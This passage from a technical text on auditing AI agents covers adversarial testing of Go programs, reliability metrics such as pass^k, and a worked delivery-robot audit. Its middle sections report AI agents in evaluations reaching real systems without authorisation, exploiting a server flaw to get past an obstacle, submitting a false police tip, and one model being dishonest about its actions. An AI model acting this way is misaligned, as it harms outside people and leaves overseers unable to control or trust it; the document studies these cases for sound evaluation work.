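In the nine rounds, training fresh opponents took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing. It uses a quality-diversity search to look for situations that cause failures, without training an opponent. But a direct search may find situations that would never arise in play. Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand. Black can always win it with a simple strategy, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40 percent of the time as Black. The position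 looks nothing like one from a real game, whereas a trained opponent has to reach its winning positions through legal moves.

A defeat is also easier to interpret in Go because the opponent is limited to legal moves and, unlike an Overcooked partner, cannot sabotage the game. The tester still has to check that the opponent is not just a better player, and its losses to amateurs are evidence that it isn't.

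### When a contrived failure matters

Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games will rarely see a ring of this kind, and the program's advice will almost always be excellent. For that user, a developer might reasonably work on more common mistakes instead. The same reasoning applies to collision avoidance, since pilots do not normally try to hit each other. Testers can judge a failure by how likely it is and how much harm it does.

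This argument is much weaker if someone gains from the agent's failure and can practise against it. A player who wants to win ranked games can download KataGo and look for weaknesses. Keeping a program private protects it only partly, because an attack on one program can also work on another. The opponent trained on KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without practising against either, though both normally beat top professionals. People have also used the ring strategy to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

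How often a failure occurs can also change after release. Rings were rare when few people knew about them, but other players learned to create them after Wang and colleagues published their results. Tseng and colleagues report that online players found new kinds of ring position, some of which were added to KataGo's training. An accurate failure rate from games played before 2022 would not have reflected games against those players.

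## Language-model agents and reliability beyond the success rate

The usual headline score for an agent built on a language model is an average over tasks, much as KataGo's rating is an average over opponents. A language model is a neural network that generates text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, and has it repeatedly take an action, read the result and choose the next action. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, the agent's success rate on the test tasks is its average total reward.

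*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average success rate hides whether an agent behaves the same way from one run to the next and how much harm it does when it fails. A formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failed task. One of the paper's examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

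### Eight successes in a row

A customer-service agent may handle the same request thousands of times, so its users care whether it succeeds every time. The measure pass^k is the chance that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the $k$ runs succeeds. If there are $T$ tasks, $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on one run of task $t$, and the runs are independent, then

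$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr).$$

Suppose agent F succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts at every task, while agent G always solves nine out of ten tasks and always fails the other one.

| Measure | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| All of 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | 43 percent | 90 percent |
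| At least one of 8 runs succeeds (pass@8) | over 99.99 percent | 90 percent |

If an agent's mean success rate is $m$, its pass^k lies between $m^k$ and $m$. It equals $m^k$ when every task is equally hard for the agent, and $m$ when the agent solves each task either always or never. A published success rate of 90 percent is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43 to 90 percent.

G is easier to manage because its developer can identify the kinds of tasks it cannot do and send them to a person. F may be more useful if a program can easily check each result, since the user can rerun F until it succeeds. But rerunning F does not undo mistakes made in a failed attempt, such as refunding the wrong customer.

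To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of those runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With four successes in five runs, this gives 0.6 for pass^2, slightly less than the 0.64 from squaring the observed success rate of 0.8. Estimating pass^8 this way requires at least eight runs per task.

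### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The second was 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

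| Group | What the testers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Injected faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under each change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
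| Safety | Had a language model check for broken rules | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency, written $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average over all tasks of

$$1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. G therefore scores 1 and F scores 0.64. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent. A task with a true success rate of 50 percent should contribute 0, but over five runs it contributes 0.2 on average.

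To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues injected failed connections, refused logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 0.2. In separate tests, they renamed and reformatted the data the tools returned, and gave each instruction in five wordings with the same meaning. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the test conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent therefore scores 0.75, the same as one that falls from 40 to 30 percent.

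Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Discrimination is the chance that the agent states higher confidence on a task it completes than on one it fails. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

### Higher accuracy, little gain in consistency

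Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, but they do not rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though Rabanser and colleagues had switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice for every model that had that option. Small rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can still change the course of a run. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

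Most agents handled injected faults and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the size of the effect varied widely between models. So an agent may recover from a failed connection but still fail when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An audit that uses only one wording for each request would miss this problem.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If a model is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, users can trust its confidence on average but can't use it to pick out the likely failures.

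The formula for outcome consistency partly supports the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, because $C_{\text{out}}$ can never be below $(2m-1)^2$. An agent with a 99 percent success rate ($m = 0.99$) must score at least 0.96. But if its failures are spread evenly over tasks, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers review a coding assistant's output before using it, whereas an unattended customer-service agent's mistakes reach the customer directly.

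### Keeping safety out of the overall score

The language-model judge checked the airline runs against four rules. The agent had to verify the customer's identity, make only authorised changes, charge or refund the right amount, and resist attempts to get around company policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare.

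The safety score follows a standard definition of risk:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation})\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}],$$

with a severity of 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If a task contains several, only the worst counts.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025, which a slight improvement in handling reworded instructions would offset. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint and allow no decline in it, which serves the same purpose as setting a separate limit on a robot's unsafe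 behavior.

The safety score is still an average, however. An agent that commits four low-level violations in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as the agent with one catastrophe. The severity measure can also mislead when read alone, because it covers only the tasks with violations. Suppose an agent commits nine low-level violations and one high-level violation in 100 tasks, and its developer then eliminates the nine. The average severity rises from 0.325 to 1, although the agent has become safer. Reporting the number of violations at each severity level avoids both problems, and Rabanser and colleagues do this for τ-bench.

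The main weakness of these safety results is the small number of tasks. τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used the other 26 and ran each one five times, for a total of 130 runs. If the runs were independent, an agent that commits a severe violation in 1 percent of runs would have a 27 percent chance of committing none in 130. Under the same assumption, 130 clean runs would put the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate at about 2.3 percent, by the rule of three. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, and if each task counts only once, the bound is about 11 percent.

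The faulty tasks distorted other measures. When an agent solved a task correctly but the answer key was wrong, its justified confidence counted as overconfidence. Removing those tasks improved predictability for nearly every agent. Rabanser and colleagues list further limits: the judge can make mistakes, each benchmark used only one program to connect the models to their tools, and nobody deliberately attacked the agents.

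### Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

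A tester who recorded only whether the agent retrieved the data would not have counted these actions. Even if the tester had watched for them, a single run would have had a 79 percent chance of showing nothing wrong. When pass^k measures conduct instead of success, the chance that eight runs all stay within scope is $(34/43)^8$, or about 15 percent.

With so few runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The rate also applies only to a hacking task with live internet access and no safeguards, so it is not the rate for ordinary users. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

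### Six runs among 141,006

Anthropic had already found related failures in its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and identified three incidents across six runs. In each incident, the agent gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

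That is one run in about 23,500. The figure is hard to interpret, because the agent could have broken into an outside system only in runs with a live connection. If most of the 141,006 runs had none, the rate among the others was much higher. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports that do not give the exposure, meaning the number of runs, hours or tool calls in which the failure could have occurred.

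The review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run, and that the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

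Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first review, but its strength depends on how rarely the two stages miss an incident. A method that misses about half of all incidents could plausibly still find four out of four known cases. A random check of the unflagged transcripts could not rule out many missed incidents either. If Anthropic read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the rate of bad transcripts could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 470,000 among those that the first scan passed over. The stronger argument for the search is that an agent can hardly break into an outside system without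 leaving some trace of internet access in its transcript.

Pan and colleagues attribute such incidents to several kinds of failure. An agent that finds a way out of the test network reveals a technical fault, and the lack of any check that stops it there is a second fault. The agent's unauthorised actions on real systems are a failure of conduct, and the weak oversight of the test is a failure of governance. Fixing the network configuration addresses only some of these. A defender of the model could still blame the test environment, since breaking into the target would have been right if the target had really been simulated. But an agent told that it is in a simulation may meet plenty of evidence that it is not, and a useful test would check whether it then stops.

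### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

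The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A judge that checked the run against that list could easily have passed it, and a measure of task completion would have counted it as a success. Compliance scores like the one Rabanser and colleagues use likewise depend on someone having written the right rule in advance.

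Severity is also difficult to score here. The website marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it never reached investigators. The consequences were minor, but the agent did nothing to limit them, and the same text could have wasted detectives' time if the spam filter had let it through. A tester who wants to know what the agent may do next time should score the action as well as its outcome.

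The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The others included running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting past a token or a fee to reach data. In one of these, described by Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and ran commands on the server through a flaw in that code.

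Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which the agent works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Mean task success favours this behaviour because an agent that stops at the obstacle scores 0 and one that gets past it can score 1. Pan and colleagues would instead count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the matter to a person.

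After these findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began changing its training and built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. As with KataGo's repairs, blocking recorded failures is only weak evidence that the tools will block new ones. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders more reliably, but makes the tests less like actual use.

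### A more capable model held back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, so by success rate it was an improvement. But tests showed that it was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the launch and turned to improving the safety of later models. It confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

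A developer can compare a model with its predecessor without first setting an acceptable rate of deception. But if deception is rare, the comparison can require many runs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, a developer needs about 2,300 runs of each model. A new model could also pass the comparison despite frequent deception if its predecessor was no better.

An agent that is dishonest about its own actions is also harder to audit. If it breaks a rule and leaves that out of its closing summary, a tester who reads only the summary will record no violation. The tester therefore has to compare the agent's reports with a separate log of the tools it used and the changes it made.

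## The steps of an audit before deployment

A log of everything an agent did is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what to look for in it. An audit therefore starts with written definitions of failure. The cases from robots to language models each used some of the following steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure, how severe each kind is, and what result the agent must achieve.
2. Log every episode with its random seed.
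3. Run a plain batch, with configurations drawn from the operating distribution.
4. Rank the episodes and watch the worst.
5. Search for more failures.
6. Replay each failure and reduce it to the smallest change that still causes it.
7. Group the failures by cause.
8. Estimate how often each kind would occur in use.
9. Repair the agent.
10. Retest it on cases that played no part in the repair.
11. Decide whether to release it.

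The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, follows a similar order, formulating the problem before turning to failure search and failure probability. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* also covers how to check the model of the environment before it covers search.

### Requirements before training

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues set out a six-stage audit procedure and try it on a simulated goods vehicle. They adapted the procedure from the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which explains how to build a safety case for a learned component.

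The vehicle has to reach a goal in an arena with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. Before training, the developers require it to reach the goal with energy to spare in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions. They train the vehicle and test it themselves. A separate team then tests it using a plan the developers have not seen, so that they cannot tune the vehicle to pass.

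| Result | Developers, 1,000 random missions | Second team, 500 random missions | Second team, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2 percent | 60.8 percent | 57.6 percent |
| Mean steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6 percent | 5.4 percent | 7.6 percent |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets the requirements on random missions but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle, so the team should revise its plans for training and testing. This decision is sensible, but the success rates do little to support it. With 250 missions, a measured 57.6 percent is compatible with a true rate of 51 to 64 percent, and the developers' 60.2 percent is compatible with a true rate of 57 to 63 percent. The vehicle would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000 missions to show with 95 percent confidence that its true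 rate exceeds 60 percent.

The unsafe-zone requirement limits each mission, but the reported figure is a mean over missions. Many missions could go far over 20 steps even with a mean of 15.5. The team should have counted those missions.

### How the threshold fixes the size of the test

Suppose agents A and B are policies for a delivery robot in simulated streets, with the same returns as before. A earns 100 on every trip, while B usually earns more but crashes on 1 percent of trips.

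Before testing, the developer defines a severe failure as a crash or any entry into the road away from a crossing, although the reward has no term for entering the road. Blocking a doorway for more than a minute is a moderate failure. Time spent within half a metre of a pedestrian has a budget of 10 seconds per trip, and it may average no more than 15 seconds over the worst tenth of trips.

The developer will release a robot only if tests show, with 95 percent confidence, that its severe-failure rate is below 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 plain trips without a severe failure. A limit of 0.01 percent would take 30,000.

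The choice of formula matters a great deal here. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a bound for a clean test based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\Pr[p \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2},$$

where $p$ is the failure rate, $p_0$ the limit and $N$ the number of episodes. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it requires about 1.8 million trips. That is roughly 600 times as many as the rule of three, which is equally valid for pass-or-fail results.

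A good robot can easily fail a test that allows no severe failures. If its true severe-failure rate is 0.02 percent, one-fifth of the limit, it has a 45 percent chance of at least one severe failure in 3,000 trips. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 10,000 trips and at most four severe failures allowed, that robot passes about 95 percent of the time, while a robot exactly at the limit passes about 3 percent of the time.

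The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose the tester plans 3,000 trips, sees one failure and continues to 4,750, where a single failure would still give a bound of 0.1 percent. After a second failure, the tester continues to 6,300. Each bound is correct for a test of that fixed length, but a robot that fails on exactly 0.1 percent of trips now has three chances to pass, so its total chance of passing rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Further extensions would raise it more.

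### The plain batch and its worst episodes

The developer begins with 1,000 plain trips for each policy, enough to find common faults before running the full test. B crashes ten times. Its failure rate is therefore probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, well above the limit, and the developer rejects it. A earns 100 on every trip, so the developer cannot find faults by sorting its trips by return. The developer checks them against the written rules and finds two trips on which A drove into the road to get around a van parked on the pavement.

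Most trips break no rule, so the tester needs some other way to decide which to watch. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called robustness, the margin by which an episode satisfies a rule. For two aircraft that must avoid a near collision, with horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$ in feet, the margin is

$$\rho = \min_t\,\max\bigl(d_h(t)-500,\; d_v(t)-100\bigr).$$

If the aircraft are at the same height and 800 feet apart at their closest point, the margin is 300 feet. A negative margin means they broke the rule. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate this measure, so a tester may need to rescale them.

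A margin can help a tester choose episodes to watch, but it is a poor way to rank agents. In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) tested simulated cars that follow another car. They measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by how fast it is closing. In 1,000 risky situations, a simple rule-based driver had shorter times on average than the trained agents, but it never crashed, while every trained agent did.

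The developer then runs a guided search on A. In 200 trips chosen by a failure predictor, A enters the road 14 more times.

### Replaying a failure and cutting it down

A seed is enough to repeat an episode only if it controls all the randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists other sources, including rounding in the physics calculations, the timing of parallel processes and delays in image processing. It cites measurements on driving simulators in which up to 74 percent of tests in some setups gave inconsistent results when repeated. The log should therefore also record the starting state, the versions of the policy and simulator, and every action and outside event.

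Even an exact replay contains many details unrelated to the failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes delta debugging, a standard method for removing them. The method compares a failing scenario with a working one and looks for a small set of differences that still causes the failure.

Suppose one of A's bad trips differs from an uneventful one in eight details, in order: rain, a dog, a parked van, low sun, two children, a downhill slope, a late start and a heavy parcel. A enters the road only if both the van and the slope are present. The program first tries each half of the list alone, and A passes both times because the van and the slope are in different halves. It then tries each quarter alone, and A passes again, so the program starts removing one quarter at a time. Without the rain and the dog, A still enters the road, so the program drops both. It continues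 with smaller pieces until only the van and the slope remain, and A passes if either one is removed. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible set, since a different order of removal might lead to a shorter list.

The reduced case must reproduce the same failure, because a shortened episode can easily fail for a new reason. *VERSE* (2026) applies reduction to the recorded steps of language-model agents. In one example, a run of 103 steps failed 14 of its task's tests. Versions with 8 and 12 steps failed only 5 of those tests, so the method rejected both. It found an acceptable shorter version for 79 percent of 298 failed runs, and the median run needed only 8 of its 129 steps.

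If the simulator or the policy is random, one replay is not enough to show whether a shortened test still causes the failure. Valle and colleagues repeat the original test, sort its failures into groups and pick the most common group as the target. They then repeat shortened tests, usually 30 times, and check whether the same kind of failure occurs often enough and with similar measurements. Faster variants of their method run most shortened tests only once and repeat the promising ones.

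One test system is a small rover that follows a track by camera. The program shortens a test by starting the rover closer to where it leaves the track. With 30 repeats, the program cut the time to failure on one circuit by an average of 78 percent, and the shortened test reproduced the failure every time. With 10 repeats, it finished in two hours instead of three and a third, but its shortened tests reproduced the failure only 56 percent of the time. Shortened tests generally reproduced failures more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out stretches where chance could send the rover along a different path.

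The developer reduces all 16 cases in which A enters the road and groups them by what remains. In 13 of them, including both from the plain batch, a van blocks a sloping pavement. In the other three, A backs off the kerb to make way for a pushchair.

### Which counts are rates

Two severe failures in 1,000 plain trips give an estimated failure rate of 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.7 percent, which the developer can publish. The search found 14 failures in 200 trips, but 7 percent is not a failure rate, because a better search would have produced a higher figure from the same robot.

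Weighted sampling does give a failure rate. Suppose delivery records show that a van blocks a sloping pavement on 1 percent of trips. The developer draws 500 such trips at random, and A enters the road on 100 of them. The estimated rate of this kind of failure across all trips is then $0.01 \times 100/500 = 0.2$ percent, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.24 percent. This is far more precise than the result from the plain batch, in which the pushchair failure did not occur and its rate could only be limited to about 0.3 percent. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the 1 percent figure, and it covers no other kind of failure. In more elaborate schemes, the tester should also report the weights, since Corso and colleagues warn that very large ones are a sign of an unreliable estimate.

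These intervals assume that episodes are independent, which is often untrue of records from actual use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars in California left autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change.

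### Repair and retest

The obvious way to fix the failures is to train the agent on them. Dagdanov and colleagues did this with their car-following agents over three rounds. In each round, they tested the agent in 8,192 situations, added those situations to a library, and trained the agent further, drawing half the episodes from the library and half at random. They then tested the final agents on 1,000 risky situations they had not trained on. The agent whose library came from an evenly spaced grid crashed in 328 of them, compared with 182 for random sampling. Agents whose libraries came from three guided searches crashed in 137, 105 and 27.

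The rule-based driver never crashed, which suggests that the situations were survivable and that the crashes reflect weaknesses in the agents. But Dagdanov and colleagues generated the test situations with the same three guided searches used in training three of the five agents. The tests were new but probably resembled those agents' training situations, which makes the comparison less fair to the other two. The tests also don't show how the best agent would handle a danger that all three searches tend to miss. Similarly, KataGo's repairs stopped recorded attacks but not newly trained ones.

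A's developer therefore sets aside a third of the streets for testing before the repair. Splitting by street is safer than splitting by trip, because two trips past the same van are nearly the same test. The developer trains A further on blocked pavements and pushchairs in the other streets, then tests it with replays of the old failures, new cases on the reserved streets, a new guided search and 3,000 new plain trips.

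If A fails and the developer uses the reserved cases for another repair, those cases become training data, and the next version must be tested on new ones. The test also becomes less reliable, though less obviously, if the developer just keeps submitting new versions until one passes. Suppose ten versions all have a true failure rate of 0.1 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The developer should report how many versions were tested.

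### Errors in the oracle and the simulator

A test oracle can contain errors that are easy to overlook. In Imrie and colleagues' paper, state 2 means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle and state 3 means that it has reached the goal. But the printed formulas require at least 60 percent of missions to end in state 2 and at most 10 percent in state 3, so a vehicle that always crashed would satisfy both. The printed reward also subtracts a penalty of minus 10 for a collision, which adds 10 points. Their results suggest that the programs were correct, but anyone who copied the formulas would train and approve the wrong vehicle.

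A tester can catch such mistakes by running the oracle on episodes with known answers. If the oracle flags all 50 planted failures, it probably misses no more than about 6 percent of failures like them. Missed failures also raise the final bound. If the oracle misses 30 percent of severe failures, the upper limit on their true rate after 3,000 apparently clean trips is 0.14 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

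An agent can also satisfy a correct oracle while behaving badly, especially if the developer used the same rules to train it. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three requirements and still damage its load. Someone therefore has to watch a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

Simulator errors can create failures or conceal them. If a simulated wheel catches on a kerb and the simulator throws the robot into the road, the robot's policy may not be at fault. If the simulator makes a wet slope grip like a dry one, the audit can miss a real failure. Imrie and colleagues assume for their example that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. A's developer should rerun some of the failures on a closed course to check whether the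 simulator created them, and some of the passes to check whether it concealed a failure.

### The result on one page

| | A | B | A after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean return | 100 | 100.88 | 98 |
| Severe failures | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe-failure rate, 95 percent confidence | 0.02 to 0.7 percent | 0.5 to 1.8 percent | below 0.1 percent |
| Trips over the cost budget | 3.1 percent | 7.4 percent | 3.2 percent |
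| Mean cost, worst 10 percent of trips | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Severe failures in 200 searched trips (not a rate) | 14 | not run | 0 |
| Worst plain trip | Enters the road to pass a van, and a car brakes hard | Hits a cyclist at full speed | Blocks a doorway for 94 seconds while a wheelchair user waits |
| Decision | Repair | Reject | Release |

The repaired robot has the lowest mean return of the three because it now waits for space beside a parked van, but it is the only one that meets the requirements. The original A might have met the severe-failure limit, since its interval extends below 0.1 percent, but the developer's rule requires evidence that the rate is below the limit. The doorway incident is a moderate failure, for which the developer set no limit in advance. The report should still describe it so that whoever approves the release knows about it.

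The approval covers only this version of the robot and the conditions of the test. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every later change and retesting whatever it affects. Imrie and colleagues' procedure also includes logging erroneous behaviour after release. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this log must include the sequence of situations and actions before each failure, because the mistake that put A in the road may have come several seconds before its wheels left the kerb.

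## Choosing which edge cases to test

The delivery robot's developer investigated parked vans because two of 1,000 plain trips had gone wrong beside one. About one in seven batches of that size would have contained no failures beside a parked van. The developer would then have needed another reason to choose vans on sloping pavements from an enormous number of possible tests.

### Ten settings with five values each

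Suppose a test has ten settings, such as the weather and the slope of the pavement, and each has five values. That makes $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ configurations. At ten seconds a run, a simulator would need about three years to run them all. A thousand simulators in parallel would finish in just over a day, but five more settings would raise that to almost ten years. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, therefore recommends exhaustive search only for small spaces of discrete values.

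Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few settings at a time. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. One run covers 45 of them at once, and 45 well-chosen runs cover them all:

1. For every choice of $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 4, give the first five settings the values $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a+2b$ and $a+3b$, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. These 25 runs cover every pair of values among those five settings.
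2. In the same runs, give settings six to ten the same values as settings one to five. The only pairs still missing are those in which a setting and its copy differ.
3. Add 20 runs in which the first five settings all take one value and the last five all take a different one.

The whole set takes seven and a half minutes. Real settings are less independent than this. For example, a car cannot turn left on a straight road. *ComOpT* (2021) excludes such impossible combinations and chooses each new driving scenario to cover as many untested combinations as it can. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), ComOpT found numerous failures in the Apollo driving system.

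Testing every pair of values can miss a failure that needs three particular values together. The ten settings have 15,000 such triples, and 45 runs can cover at most 5,400 of them. Even when a run covers a pair that can cause a failure, the failure may not occur on that run. The delivery robot entered the road on a fifth of its trips past a van on a slope, so a tester would have to run that configuration 14 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Varying only these ten settings also won't reveal a failure that depends on changing another setting.

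### What each way of choosing can find

The testers in the seven cases cut down the possibilities in different ways, and several of them used more than one.

| Basis for choosing | Example | Tends to find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' imagination | Overcooked unit tests | Mistakes in situations with an obvious right answer | Failures in situations nobody thought of |
| Past failures | Replayed humanoid falls, KataGo's repairs | Old faults that remain or return | New kinds of failure |
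| Learned predictor | Simulated drivers and humanoids | Rare failures that weaker versions of the agent had more often | Failures unlike any in the training record |
| Likelihood | Aircraft collision avoidance | The most probable route to failure from a given start | A worse but less likely failure from the same start |
| Natural frequency | Random layouts for Safety-Gymnasium robots | Common failures, with their true rates | Failures much rarer than one in the number of runs |
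| Trained opponent | Go programs | Weaknesses that a rival could exploit repeatedly | Failures that no opponent can bring about |
| Random perturbation | Faults and rewordings given to language-model agents | Sensitivity to small changes | Failures that need a kind of change nobody included |

A poor method of choosing tests can do much worse than random testing. Lin and colleagues also tested a generative model that learns to propose test cases and tends to propose extreme ones. In Mountain Car, where the failures lie near the middle of the range, it found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, even though the other 19 each ran to 100,000 tests. Random testing needed about 2,200 tests on average to find one. Choosing the hardest cases has a similar weakness, because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this, so they spread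 some of their tests evenly.

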